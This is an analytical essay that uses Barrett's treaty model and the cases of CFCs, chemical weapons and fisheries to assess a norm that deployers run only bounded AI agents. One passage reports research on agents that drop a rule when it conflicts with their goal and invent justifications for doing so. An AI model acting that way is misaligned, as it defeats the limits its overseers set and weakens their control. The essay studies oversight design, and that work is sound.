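# Cheap substitutes, concentrated producers and observable violations as conditions for successful restraint

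## Free riders, restraint agreements and bounded AI agents

States and firms sometimes agree to stop doing something that benefits them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that broke down the ozone layer. In the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, they renounced chemical weapons and promised to destroy their stocks. Fishing states have signed many agreements to take fewer fish from shared waters. The results have varied widely. CFC production for refrigerators and sprays has all but ended, chemical weapons have become rare without disappearing, and many shared fish stocks kept shrinking while the agreements to protect them were in force.

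A restraint regime is a set of rules under which states or firms agree not to make, use or take something that each could gain from. Such regimes all face a similar difficulty, which is that everyone benefits from restraint (through an intact ozone layer, for example, or a fish stock that can breed), but only those who hold back bear the burden. A free rider is a party that benefits from others' restraint without sharing that burden. A defector is a party that breaks the restraint, whether or not it ever agreed to it. Most defectors are free riders, but some free riders are not defectors. For example, a country that never had a use for CFCs benefits from others' restraint without breaking it.

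Nobody can hold countries to a treaty the way a national court can hold parties to a contract. The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, took this to be the essential feature of environmental treaties. A lasting treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving or breaking it, given how the others would respond.

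Explanations of why some restraint agreements hold often rely on three features. The first is an affordable substitute for whatever the parties give up. The second is concentrated production, where an agreement among a few firms or states covers nearly all of the supply. This helps most when those producers gain from complying. The third is that someone other than the violator can detect a breach soon enough to respond. The same features can help judge the proposal that people and firms should run only "bounded" AI agents.

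### What makes an agent bounded

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions in an environment such as a web browser or a company's code. The developer trains the model, and the deployer runs it as an agent and sets its task and permissions. One company may do both. If the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the model is open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can download, alter and deploy it.

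A bounded agent is an AI agent with deliberate limits on its goal, permitted actions, running time or resources. An unbounded agent pursues an open-ended goal with few such limits. The difference is one of degree. An agent given an hour to fix one failing test in one code repository is tightly bounded, while an agent given a company's bank account, no time limit and the instruction to increase profits is almost unbounded.

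An agent with a limited goal stops when the result is good enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the simplest version, the "satisficer", which takes the first action that clears a threshold. A more careful version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human would probably take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top slice. Taylor proved that the expected harm of drawing from the top 10% is at most ten times that of drawing from the whole distribution, and that for the top 1% it is at most a hundred times. If a human in the job would cause some disaster once in 10,000 tries, the 10% quantilizer would cause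 it at most once in 1,000.

A plain satisficer can clear its threshold by building a second agent that maximises, a loophole MIRI acknowledges. A quantilizer avoids this as long as such a handover is very unlikely under the ordinary distribution, so the designer's specification of that distribution matters a lot. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes a different design, in which the agent aims for an expected total within a target range and chooses among the qualifying actions based on safety and performance.

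A deployer can limit an agent's permitted actions by withholding tools or by requiring approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats the first as a limit on "agency" and the second as a limit on "autonomy", the extent to which an agent operates without its user's involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency but may run all day unsupervised, while an agent with many tools may stop to ask before it acts. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives agency and autonomy separate five-step scales. It adds that data protection law, the EU's AI Act and internal security policies already set some of the limits by closing off certain data and reserving certain decisions for humans.

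The crudest limits are on time or resources, where the agent stops once it has used up its allotted time, money or computation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats resource budgets and termination decisions as basic matters of agent design. In practice, deployers combine different kinds of limits. Google DeepMind uses the phrase "bounded autonomy" for agents that carry out well-scoped tasks with a clearly limited set of resources, which restricts both the task and the means. The same document also describes a limit on the planning horizon, but that limit comes from training, so a deployer without access to the training process cannot set it.

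The word "bounded" has an older and different use in computer science. Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality" means that every real decision-maker has limited information, computing power and time. Russell and Subramanian built on this idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, where a bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine and task environment allow. In that sense every agent is bounded, even one with a data centre and no instruction to stop. The limits that matter for a restraint regime are those that somebody chose and could remove.

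Somebody could remove them because, as several of these works agree, an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. Feng and colleagues argue that even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before each step. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), writing from inside ExxonMobil, make the same distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They rate what an agent can do on one five-level scale and what the organisation allows it to do on another. They describe a data engineering agent that the company holds below the level its abilities would support. At the third level of permission, a human approves the agent's actions, or the actions are reversible or accompanied by some safeguard. At the fourth, the agent carries out open-ended work within fixed constraints and nobody approves the individual steps. A norm would have to draw its line somewhere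 around these two levels. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the third level or lower, but this is only a forecast by one firm's engineers.

### The norm, and who would break it

The norm to examine is that deployers run only bounded agents. The defector is a deployer who lifts the limits for an advantage.

Coding agents give some idea of the advantage of loosening limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that team and enterprise users who let the company's coding agent proceed without approving each action ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a code base). The figure is the vendor's own, and teams that ship a lot may be quicker to adopt the mode. These users aren't defecting, since no norm forbids the change. Anthropic also reports that users approved 97% of the requests anyway, which suggests that the lost safeguard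 was weak. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, describes experienced users moving towards automatic approval while interrupting the agent more often during complex tasks. Limits can therefore loosen through habit, without anyone deciding to seek an advantage.

Rivalry is another motive for defection. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money but built up a private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe play, and appetite for risk alone did not explain it. The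 experiment was a stylised game about building AI, and deployment may differ. Still, it suggests that an agent that is not especially greedy may defect simply because it believes a competitor has already lifted its limits.

An agent that breaks its limits by itself is a different problem from free riding. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that drop a rule when it conflicts with a goal and produce elaborate justifications for doing so. The paper proposes an engineering remedy, which is to shield the system's planning component from the pressure. Such an agent is like a leaking storage tank, and a free rider is like the owner of a secret factory. The tank and the factory both release CFCs, but only the factory owner is responding to incentives that a treaty could change. The two problems can overlap, because a deployer who has quietly removed an agent's limits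 can blame the agent.

The four cases line up as follows.

| Case | What parties give up | What they use or do instead | Who supplies it | What a violation looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Making and using the chemicals | Other coolants, propellants and foaming agents | Chemical companies | Production or trade after the phase-out date |
| Chemical weapons | Making, keeping and using them | Conventional arms and other deterrents | State weapons programmes, with inputs from civilian industry | A hidden stock or plant; an attack |
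| Fish stocks | Part of the catch | Other stocks, farmed fish, or a smaller catch now for a larger one later | Fishing fleets under many flags | Catch above quota, in closed waters or off the books |
| Bounded agents | Running unbounded agents | Bounded agents plus human work | Developers train the models; deployers run them | A deployer removes a stopping point, a permission check or a budget |

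### Barrett's model of who signs

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many parties a self-enforcing agreement can hold. He takes N identical countries, each of which either cooperates (holds back) or defects. If z countries cooperate, the payoffs are:

- to a defector: bz
- to a cooperator: −c + dz

In Barrett's model, restraint lowers a country's own payoff by c. Each cooperating country adds d to the payoff of every cooperator, itself included, and b to the payoff of every defector. Barrett sets c > d ≥ b > 0, so a country that holds back alone loses more than it gains from its own restraint. He also assumes that the total payoff rises with every extra cooperator. Together these conditions create a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all cooperated.

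A treaty changes the order of play. First, each country decides whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to hold back, maximising their joint payoff. The other countries decide last, each for itself, and they defect. With k signatories, each signatory gets −c + dk if they all hold back and zero if they all defect, so they hold back only when k is greater than c/d. The stable number of signatories is the smallest integer above c/d.

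Suppose there are 20 countries, with b = d = 1 and a cost of c = 4.5, and five of them sign. Each signatory earns −4.5 + 5 = 0.5, and each of the fifteen outsiders earns 5. A signatory would still not gain by leaving, because the remaining four would each earn −0.5 if they continued, so they would stop and the country that left would earn nothing. Each signatory is therefore pivotal. A sixth country has no reason to join, because it would earn 1.5 as a signatory and already earns 5 as an outsider.

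Now let the cost of restraint vary.

| Cost c | Who holds back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all 20 | Total if all 20 held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 20 signatories | 0.5 | none outside | 10 | 10 |
| 4.5 | 5 signatories | 0.5 | 5 | 77.5 | 310 |
| 1.5 | 2 signatories | 0.5 | 2 | 37 | 370 |
| 0.8 | all 20, with or without a treaty | 19.2 | none outside | 384 | 384 |

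Surprisingly, in the middle rows, the treaty shrinks from five members to two when the cost of restraint falls by two-thirds. The five had stayed together because each expected the others to abandon the agreement if it left. At a cost of 1.5, that threat is no longer credible. If one of the five left, the other four would still earn 2.5 each by continuing, so they would continue, and the one that left would earn 4 instead of 3.5. Members therefore leave until only two remain.

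The row with a cost of 0.8 falls outside Barrett's condition that c exceeds d. A country's own restraint costs it 0.8 and brings it a benefit of 1, so it gains even if no other country joins. A cheaper substitute therefore removes the dilemma only once its cost falls below the country's own benefit from restraint. A smaller price cut can leave a voluntary treaty with fewer members than before.

Barrett thought that CFCs were close to the bottom row, at least for rich countries, because the benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country followed. The top row illustrates his more pessimistic result that, in his model, full cooperation among many countries is self-enforcing only when they have little to gain from it. All 20 countries sign, but the treaty gains them only 10 units in total, compared with the more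 than 300 available in the cheaper cases.

Barrett argues that repeated dealings between countries do not guarantee full cooperation, because governments can renegotiate. In repeated games, patient players can sustain almost any outcome by threatening to punish defection for ever. Between governments that threat is not credible, because after a breach they would all prefer to forgive and start afresh. With milder punishments that the others would want to carry out, full cooperation survives only if N is no larger than (b + c)/d. When b equals d, this is the same limit as in the treaty game.

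Actual treaties seem to contradict the model. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries and notes that more than three quarters have over five. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that every country can sign a treaty that requires too little of each. Free riding then takes the form of weak obligations. This is plausible, but it means that counting members is not a fair test of the model. A fair test has to consider the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement changes what its parties would otherwise have done.

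The model assumes that countries are identical, which real countries are not. Barrett also warned against applying the results to firms, because courts can enforce lawful contracts between firms, and firms whose cooperation is illegal cannot negotiate openly. Most deployers of AI agents are firms or individuals under some government. A state could write the norm into law and enforce it domestically, but the free-rider problem would then reappear among states.

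### Catching a defector

Barrett assumes that everybody sees what everybody does. A real violator hides, so the model needs one more condition. A party tempted to cheat compares what it gains before anyone notices with what it expects to lose afterwards. Deterrence works if

probability of detection × penalty > gain made before detection.

Suppose that all 20 countries have agreed to hold back, with a cost of restraint c = 4.5 and a payoff period of one year. An honest party earns 15.5 a year, while a secret defector earns 19, which is 3.5 more. If outsiders need two years to notice, the defector gains an extra 7. If the chance that they notice at all is one half, the penalty has to exceed 14, nearly a year's payoff for an honest party. Detection within one year would lower that threshold to 7. A substitute that reduced c to 1.5 would lower it to 2, even if detection still took two years,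 because the defector's extra gain would be only 0.5 a year. These figures are minimums, since a violator whom nobody catches keeps receiving the extra payoff.

A cheaper substitute helps deterrence whatever its initial price, but it can shrink a treaty that relies only on the members' threat to quit. The results differ because the only punishment in the treaty game is that the others stop cooperating, and they become less willing to do that as restraint gets cheaper. The deterrence condition assumes a separate penalty, such as the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with outsiders.

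In the formula, a very large penalty can make up for poor detection. Barrett explains why this often fails in practice. Punishing usually hurts the punishers too, and a bigger penalty hurts them more, which makes the threat less credible. He adds that the largest breach a member can commit is to behave as if it had never joined. An agreement that can deter countries from staying out can therefore also deter members from cheating, if the cheating is detected.

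### Where the three conditions enter, and how to score them

A cheap substitute lowers c, the net cost of going without the restrained thing. This cost determines the gain from cheating, which is c − d per period when b equals d. Once c falls below d, nobody has a reason to cheat.

The model represents concentration through N, the number of producers. At a cost of 4.5, it gives five signatories whether the world has five producers or two hundred, so the treaty covers all production in the first case and very little in the second. The further requirement that producers gain from complying again concerns c, the cost of restraint, which is negative for a firm that expects to earn more from the substitute than from the old product.

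Observability enters through the probability of detection and through the delay, which multiplies the gain.

Scoring the three conditions separately is more informative than adding them into a total, because the importance of each depends on the others. If each party benefits from restraint even when the others don't restrain themselves, the number of parties and the ability to monitor them hardly matter. If restraint is against a party's interests and nobody can detect a breach, the size of the penalty is irrelevant because the expected penalty is zero.

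| Condition | Test | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable substitute | Would a party switch if it counted only its own costs and benefits and nobody else switched? | Yes, for most uses and most parties | For some uses or parties only, or only if others help to pay | No, for nearly all |
| Concentrated producers | Do ten or fewer firms or states control at least nine tenths of supply, and do they gain from complying? | Both | One of the two | Neither |
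| Observable violation | Can outsiders detect a sizeable breach and name the violator before the gain outgrows any penalty they would really impose? | Usually, and without the violator's help | They find out late, cannot tell who did it, or need the violator's consent to look | Most breaches stay hidden |

The thresholds of ten producers and nine tenths of supply are conventions, so a case close to either one should have a comment along with its score. The score should describe conditions when the parties took on the obligation, with later changes recorded separately. Substitutes get cheaper, new producers appear and instruments improve, often because the agreement exists, so scoring later conditions would make a successful regime seem to have had easy conditions from the start.

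## Substitutes for CFCs, chemical weapons and fish

### What "cheap" meant for CFCs

Substitutes for CFCs were expensive per kilogram, although a common explanation for the end of CFCs is that cheap substitutes existed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give a projected price of 5 to 10 times that of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most widely used CFCs. According to Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, manufacturers around 1981 expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, which was enough to make them stop their research.

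The price mattered less to people buying refrigerators, because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a new one. If it made up 1% of the cost, for example, a five- to tenfold rise in its price would make the refrigerator 4% to 9% more expensive. Maxwell and Briscoe found that the industries using CFCs worried more about their existing equipment, and wanted the change to coincide with new products so that it wouldn't make that equipment obsolete.

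Some uses of CFCs were also much easier to replace than others. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants could replace aerosol cans at no extra cost, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Other users could recover and recycle their CFCs or waste less. One existing chemical, HCFC-22, suited some foams, and American regulators approved it for fast-food packaging in 1988, but its toxicity limited its use elsewhere. CFCs were hardest to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning. The best candidates, such as HFC-134a, were similar enough to CFCs to work with few changes to equipment, but no firm had experience selling them. Dugoua describes the cost of replacing CFCs as a curve that starts low and flat, then becomes steep and uncertain. The 50% cut that governments agreed to in 1987 probably lay mostly on the flat part.

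Governments were the parties to the Montreal Protocol, and besides the effects on companies and their customers, a government also counts the damage that CFCs do to its population. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the costs and benefits of regulation in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* of August 1988, which covers American costs up to 2075 and benefits to Americans born before that year. Three of its scenarios are below, in billions of 1985 dollars. Halons are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

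| Scenario | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC use frozen at 1986 levels in participating countries | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| CFCs cut by 50% and halons frozen, as in the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The last row matters most for judging whether a substitute is affordable, meaning that a party would switch even if nobody else did. On these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent if it had acted alone. Barrett considers CFCs an easy case for rich countries because of calculations like this.

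The table's cost figure is probably low. It uses $24 billion, the bottom of EPA's range of $24 billion to $65 billion for its strictest option, but even tripling the cost would hardly change the result. The benefit is far more uncertain. Nearly all of it comes from preventing up to 3.7 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075, with each life assigned a standard value. Crops, fish stocks and plastics contribute comparatively little. EPA also assumed that without regulation CFC use would keep growing until 2050 and at least half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, remarks that the agency may have had an interest in making the agreement look desirable. He adds that Americans' perception of the costs and benefits was what mattered politically, and that no systematic analysis at the time pointed the other way.

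The result also depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which analysts reduce the value of a benefit for each year of delay. Companies would pay for new chemicals immediately, while the avoided cancers would be spread over more than a century. At a rate of 2%, a benefit of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $138 today. At 7% it is worth $1.15, which is 120 times less. As a harsh test, suppose that all the benefits lay a century away and the analysts switched from 2% to 7%, while the cost stayed at $21 billion. The benefit of the joint agreement would fall to about $30 billion, still more than the cost, but the benefit of acting alone would fall to about $11 billion, which is less than the cost. The real effect would be milder, because many of the cancers would come sooner and the later costs would shrink too, but the case for acting alone is still more fragile than the case for acting together.

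Sunstein notes that the analysts chose a low discount rate. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, explains that officials saw this choice as partly ethical. Once they gave future generations the same weight as living people, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

EPA published its final figures eleven months after governments signed the protocol, so they can't have persuaded anyone to sign, but similar figures did play a part. According to Sunstein, an analysis by the President's Council of Economic Advisers settled a dispute between EPA and the White House budget office, which had been sceptical of strict controls. The National Security Archive (2024) has published declassified records of the White House analysis, which also found that doing nothing would cost far more than the ban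 would cost industry.

A substitute can be cheap for a country but too expensive for a company. Richard Heckert, who later ran DuPont, the largest CFC producer, wrote that the substitutes could never compete at the prices of the early 1980s. A manufacturer that switched alone would have lost customers to rivals still selling CFCs. Regulation removed that disadvantage, and DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986.

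### Did the substitutes come before the treaty?

If the substitutes were ready before 1987, the Montreal Protocol may have done little more than confirm a change that was already under way. This would fit Barrett's pessimistic result, in which countries cooperate fully only when they have little to gain from doing so. Sunstein leans towards this reading, writing that American industry began to shift its position in 1986, apparently because it had made significant progress on safe substitutes. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980.

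Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, held the opposite view. He wrote that the protocol was moving industry in directions that people had considered impossible two years earlier. Dugoua points out that his evidence was articles in a newspaper and a trade magazine, so she measured the change herself. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published her study in 2025.

She listed 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She then searched American patents and the scientific literature for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names) and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. She dated each patent by its application date, which is closer to the time of invention than the approval date.

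Research on the 14 molecules might have grown after 1987 because chemical research as a whole was growing. To allow for this, Dugoua used a comparison group of hazardous air pollutants, a legal category that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses many of these chemicals in similar ways, but they are unrelated to the ozone layer. She picked the 28 pollutants whose counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the 14 molecules before 1987. Her main difference-in-differences estimate is the rise for the substitutes minus the rise for these 28 pollutants.

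Before the protocol, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than the comparison would predict, an increase of almost 400%. For articles, the increase was about 13 a year up to 1995, which she reports as 576% in her results section and rounds down to 500% in her introduction. The effect on patents becomes statistically significant in 1989, two years after the signing, and the effect on articles in 1990.

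Dugoua acknowledges that these figures count some documents more than once, because more than a third of the patents mention several of the molecules. In a second analysis, she treated the 14 molecules as one and counted each document once. She compared the total with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. The increases were much smaller, at about 135% for patents and 177% for articles. These estimates seem safer to quote, and they still mean that patenting more than doubled.

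The timing of patent applications suggests that the low count before 1987 was not a result of firms keeping finished inventions secret. Several firms were working on the same molecules, and whoever filed first would own the invention. Once the protocol had guaranteed a market, any firm with finished inventions would have rushed to file them, and patents should have jumped within months. Dugoua plotted the applications by month and found that they rose gradually, and that the increase was similar among newcomers and firms that had patented substitutes before. However, in the weeks after the signing, DuPont and Allied, another large American producer, filed some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so the two companies probably did have a head start on some of the technology.

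Other events around 1987 may also have contributed to the rise in patents. British scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in March 1988 scientists showed that CFCs caused it. Dugoua checked whether consumer pressure could explain the rise by looking at six substitutes used in products consumers never encounter, such as industrial chillers. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these too. But firms may also have expected their own governments to regulate CFCs whatever happened in Montreal. Maxwell and Briscoe report that an environmental manager at DuPont thought strict domestic rules were inevitable by 1986 unless the industry acted. Dugoua's estimate can't isolate the effect of signing the treaty, because it also covers the later amendments and the national laws that followed, compared with a world in which countries took only limited action by themselves.

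Much of the disagreement seems to be about what "available" means. For example, DuPont had a process for making HFC-134a in 1980, yet patents mentioning it averaged one a year before 1987 and about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Chemists knew the molecule, but nobody had tested its toxicity thoroughly, built a full-scale plant or adapted refrigerators to use it. In 1987 industry could reasonably expect an affordable substitute within a few years, and publicly conceded this, but it didn't have one to sell. Dugoua accordingly describes the protocol as an agreement whose costs the parties *expected* to be low. The modest first target pushed firms into research, which lowered the cost of going further, and in 1990 and 1992 governments agreed to the full ban they had failed to negotiate in 1987.

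The replacements for CFCs also caused problems. HCFCs still damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs, so the parties later set dates for ending their use as well. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to cut HFCs in stages, beginning a second round of substitution about thirty years after the first.

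### Methyl bromide under the same treaty

Methyl bromide is an example of a chemical restricted under the Montreal Protocol whose users expected a worse substitute. Farmers inject the gas into soil before planting strawberries or tomatoes to kill weeds, fungi and worms in one treatment, but it also destroys ozone. In 1997 the parties agreed that industrial countries would stop using it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, with some exemptions.

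The alternatives tended to control only some of the pests, so growers had to combine several, and the results varied with soil and climate. A coolant at ten times the price adds only a little to the cost of a working refrigerator, but a farmer who switches to a less effective fumigant can lose part of the harvest, which is worth far more than the gas. American growers also feared losing sales to competitors, among them Chinese growers who used very little methyl bromide.

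Experts disagree about whether the losses would have been large. The treaty's technical committee said in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95% of uses, and in 2003 that they were viable for strawberries and tomatoes. Economists funded by California's strawberry industry predicted serious losses for some growers, while other economists thought growers would bear only a fraction of the costs claimed. Unlike DuPont, the companies making methyl bromide had no replacement to sell, so they had no reason to promote the alternatives.

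The wording of the exemptions favoured the growers. For CFCs, a government had to show that a use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, the government requesting the exemption only had to judge that going without would cause "significant market disruption". The United States obtained exemptions for almost 10,000 tonnes for strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, the year use was supposed to end. Its exemptions still exceeded 5,000 tonnes in 2007, and by 2009 it held more than 90% of the world total.

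These exemptions have since dwindled. A decision on the United Nations Environment Programme's website allows Canada one category of critical use for 2025 and records Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026. It also notes that a combination of alternatives can give excellent results and that some other countries have stopped applying. Exporters and quarantine services may still fumigate goods with methyl bromide, a use the phase-out never covered. EPA's *Methyl Bromide* gives the example of nuts that exporters treat just before shipping because the destination country requires it. The substitute was good enough in the end, but its shortcomings, or the growers' fear of them, delayed the end of farm use by well over a decade.

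### Chemical weapons and what armies use instead

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) that modern armies lose very little by giving up chemical weapons. Gas drifts with the wind, soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive it, and attackers have to wear the same cumbersome gear to advance through it. For an army that moves quickly and aims accurately, an explosive shell usually achieves more than a gas shell. On this account, the strongest states banned a weapon they no longer needed, and the states that kept using it were those whose armies couldn't fight in the modern way.

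The political scientist Richard Price gives a different explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He asks why gas remained taboo when people got used to many other new weapons they had first condemned as barbaric. He traces the taboo to a declaration at The Hague in 1899, in which governments renounced shells designed to spread poisonous gas before anybody had a useful one. A prohibition therefore already existed when armies used gas in the First World War, and abstaining from it later became a mark of a "civilised" state. Price doesn't accept that armies abstained merely because gas was useless. An army that never expects to use a weapon has little reason to train with it or improve it, so the taboo can make the weapon less useful.

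The Second World War gives some support to each side. The major powers held large stocks of gas but didn't use it on the battlefield against one another. In Europe, fear of retaliation is enough to explain their restraint. It explains less in the Pacific in 1945, where the United States held back even though Japan had little ability to respond in kind. On the other hand, Britain dropped its offensive chemical programme in the 1950s, decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention, while it was acquiring nuclear weapons. A nuclear deterrent can replace gas as a threat as well as in battle. Egypt and Syria had no such replacement, and both stayed out of the convention in 1993. Syria joined only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and continued to use chlorine afterwards.

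Recent cases suggest that military usefulness still matters. In 2025 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, reported that samples from Ukrainian front-line positions contained CS, a tear gas. Police may use CS against rioters, but the convention forbids it in war. The OPCW did not say in its reports who had released it. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services accused Russia of widely using tear gas and chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent from the First World War, to drive soldiers out of their shelters. Russia denies this. The United States concluded in 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies. In February 2026 Britain and four other European countries accused Russia of having killed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart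 frogs, which Russia also denies.

The use of chemical weapons persists where the conventional alternative is worst. It isn't limited to badly equipped armies, since Russia has plenty of modern weapons. Explosives are good at destroying troops in the open but less good at reaching people in a deep trench, and a bullet is a poor replacement for a poison when the killer wants the death to look natural. The taboo seems to explain why every accused government denies the charge instead of defending the weapon. It discourages use, but it hasn't been enough to stop it where the military or political advantage is large.

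### What a fishing crew could do instead

A crew that has to catch less fish loses income and usually has no equally good way to replace it. Because some of a boat's costs are fixed, its surplus falls by a larger percentage than its catch. A boat might earn 100 a year from its catch, spend 30 on fuel, ice and other costs that vary with the catch, and owe 40 for loans, insurance and maintenance whether it sails or not, leaving a surplus of 30. If its quota falls by 30%, it earns 70, spends 21 and still owes 40, so its surplus drops by 70%, to 9.

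Switching to another species helps if its stock is healthy and open to fishing. Something like this happened in Newfoundland after Canada closed the northern cod fishery in 1992 and put roughly 30,000 people out of work. Snow crab and shrimp became more valuable than the cod had been. But the new fisheries employed fewer people, and not every region has such a stock. Neighbouring stocks are often already under pressure, and displaced boats add to it. Jobs on land may require a crew to move away, and a trawler has little value except for fishing.

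The main substitute for a fish caught today is a larger catch later, since a stock that recovers can yield more every year. This works for a single owner. But if a tonne of fish left in the sea grows into a tonne and a half, and 20 crews share the stock equally, the crew that left it there gets back only 0.075 tonnes. The later catch is therefore an adequate substitute only if the other crews hold back too, and even then a crew with a loan payment due next month may not be able to wait. CFCs were different because the United States expected to gain from its own cuts even if no other country made any.

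For consumers, farmed fish is a substitute for wild fish. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, 2022 was the first year in which farms produced more aquatic animals than fishing boats did. Yet the wild catch has stayed roughly level for decades, so farmed fish seems mostly to have met additional demand. It can lower the price of some wild fish, making overfishing less profitable, but crews who earn less per fish may try to catch more to cover their fixed costs. Some farms also use feed made with meal and oil from wild fish.

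Governments can also pay people to stop fishing through buyouts, in which owners give up a boat or a licence for money. The payment is the nearest thing to a substitute for the lost income, but it normally goes to the owner, and a hired deckhand may get nothing. *Subsidies, Buybacks, and Sustainable Fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) showed that buyouts can also backfire. If owners expect future buyouts, building too many boats becomes less risky. The owners who remain may also spend their higher profits on better engines and nets, which restores some of the fishing power the government paid to remove.

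Subsidy reform reduces what a crew gains from fishing. Sala and colleagues estimated in *The economics of fishing the high seas* (2018) that more than half of the high-seas fishing grounds would be unprofitable at current fishing rates without subsidies. Where that is true, a government could save money by cutting subsidies and also reduce what crews give up by fishing less. A World Trade Organization agreement that came into force in September 2025 bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing on overfished stocks and for fishing in unregulated parts of the high seas. It doesn't yet cover the general subsidies for fuel and boats that build up oversized fleets. Losing a subsidy also lowers crews' income, so the reform makes overfishing less attractive without giving them another way to earn a living.

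### Scores for the first condition

The scores below apply the test of an affordable substitute to conditions when the parties took on the obligation.

| Case | Score | Reason | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Met | By its own estimate, the United States gained from cutting CFCs alone. Other industrial countries faced similar dangers and could use the same cheap reductions. | Research made a full ban affordable, and richer countries paid towards the switch in poorer ones. |
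| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Partly met | Well-armed states had better weapons for most battles, and some had nuclear deterrents. Weaker states often had neither. | Trench warfare and secret killings have shown where conventional arms are a poor replacement. |
| Fish stocks | Not met | Most crews could not replace the income, and the larger future catch depended on others' restraint. | Buyouts and subsidy reform help in some fisheries, at public expense or at the crews'. |

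The CFC score is the hardest to decide. It would be "partly met" for developing countries, which accepted limits only with a ten-year delay and later with financial help, and "not met" for a chemical company deciding alone in 1981. Methyl bromide is rated "partly met" because many users had workable alternatives but the strawberry growers, at least by their own account, did not.

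## What a user gives up by choosing a bounded agent

Under a norm against unbounded AI agents, the substitute is a bounded agent, often running on the same model. The user's net loss is the work, speed or profit given up by keeping the limits, minus any damage the limits prevent. Waiting for a person's approval causes a different loss from a narrow set of permissions, a cap on running time or a goal that stops at "good enough". No published study appears to isolate the loss from any of these limits in ordinary work by giving identical agents the same jobs with and without the limit. The evidence consists of usage records, cost models and small experiments, so any estimate is rough.

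### Waiting for a person

An approval step takes the reviewer's time and delays the agent. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and human workers on the same tasks. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The people charged $24.79 per task on average, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on its model. If a person then checks the result, and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the job, the cost rises from $2.39 to about $7.35. The work then takes about 32% as long as a person would need, compared with 12% unchecked. The user still saves 70% of the money, but the check accounts for two thirds of the remaining cost.

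Human oversight also costs far more than running the model in the two hypothetical worked examples in *ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of software agents. Running the model costs about 5.5% as much as oversight for a simple form field, and about 23% as much for a complex feature that people check only lightly.

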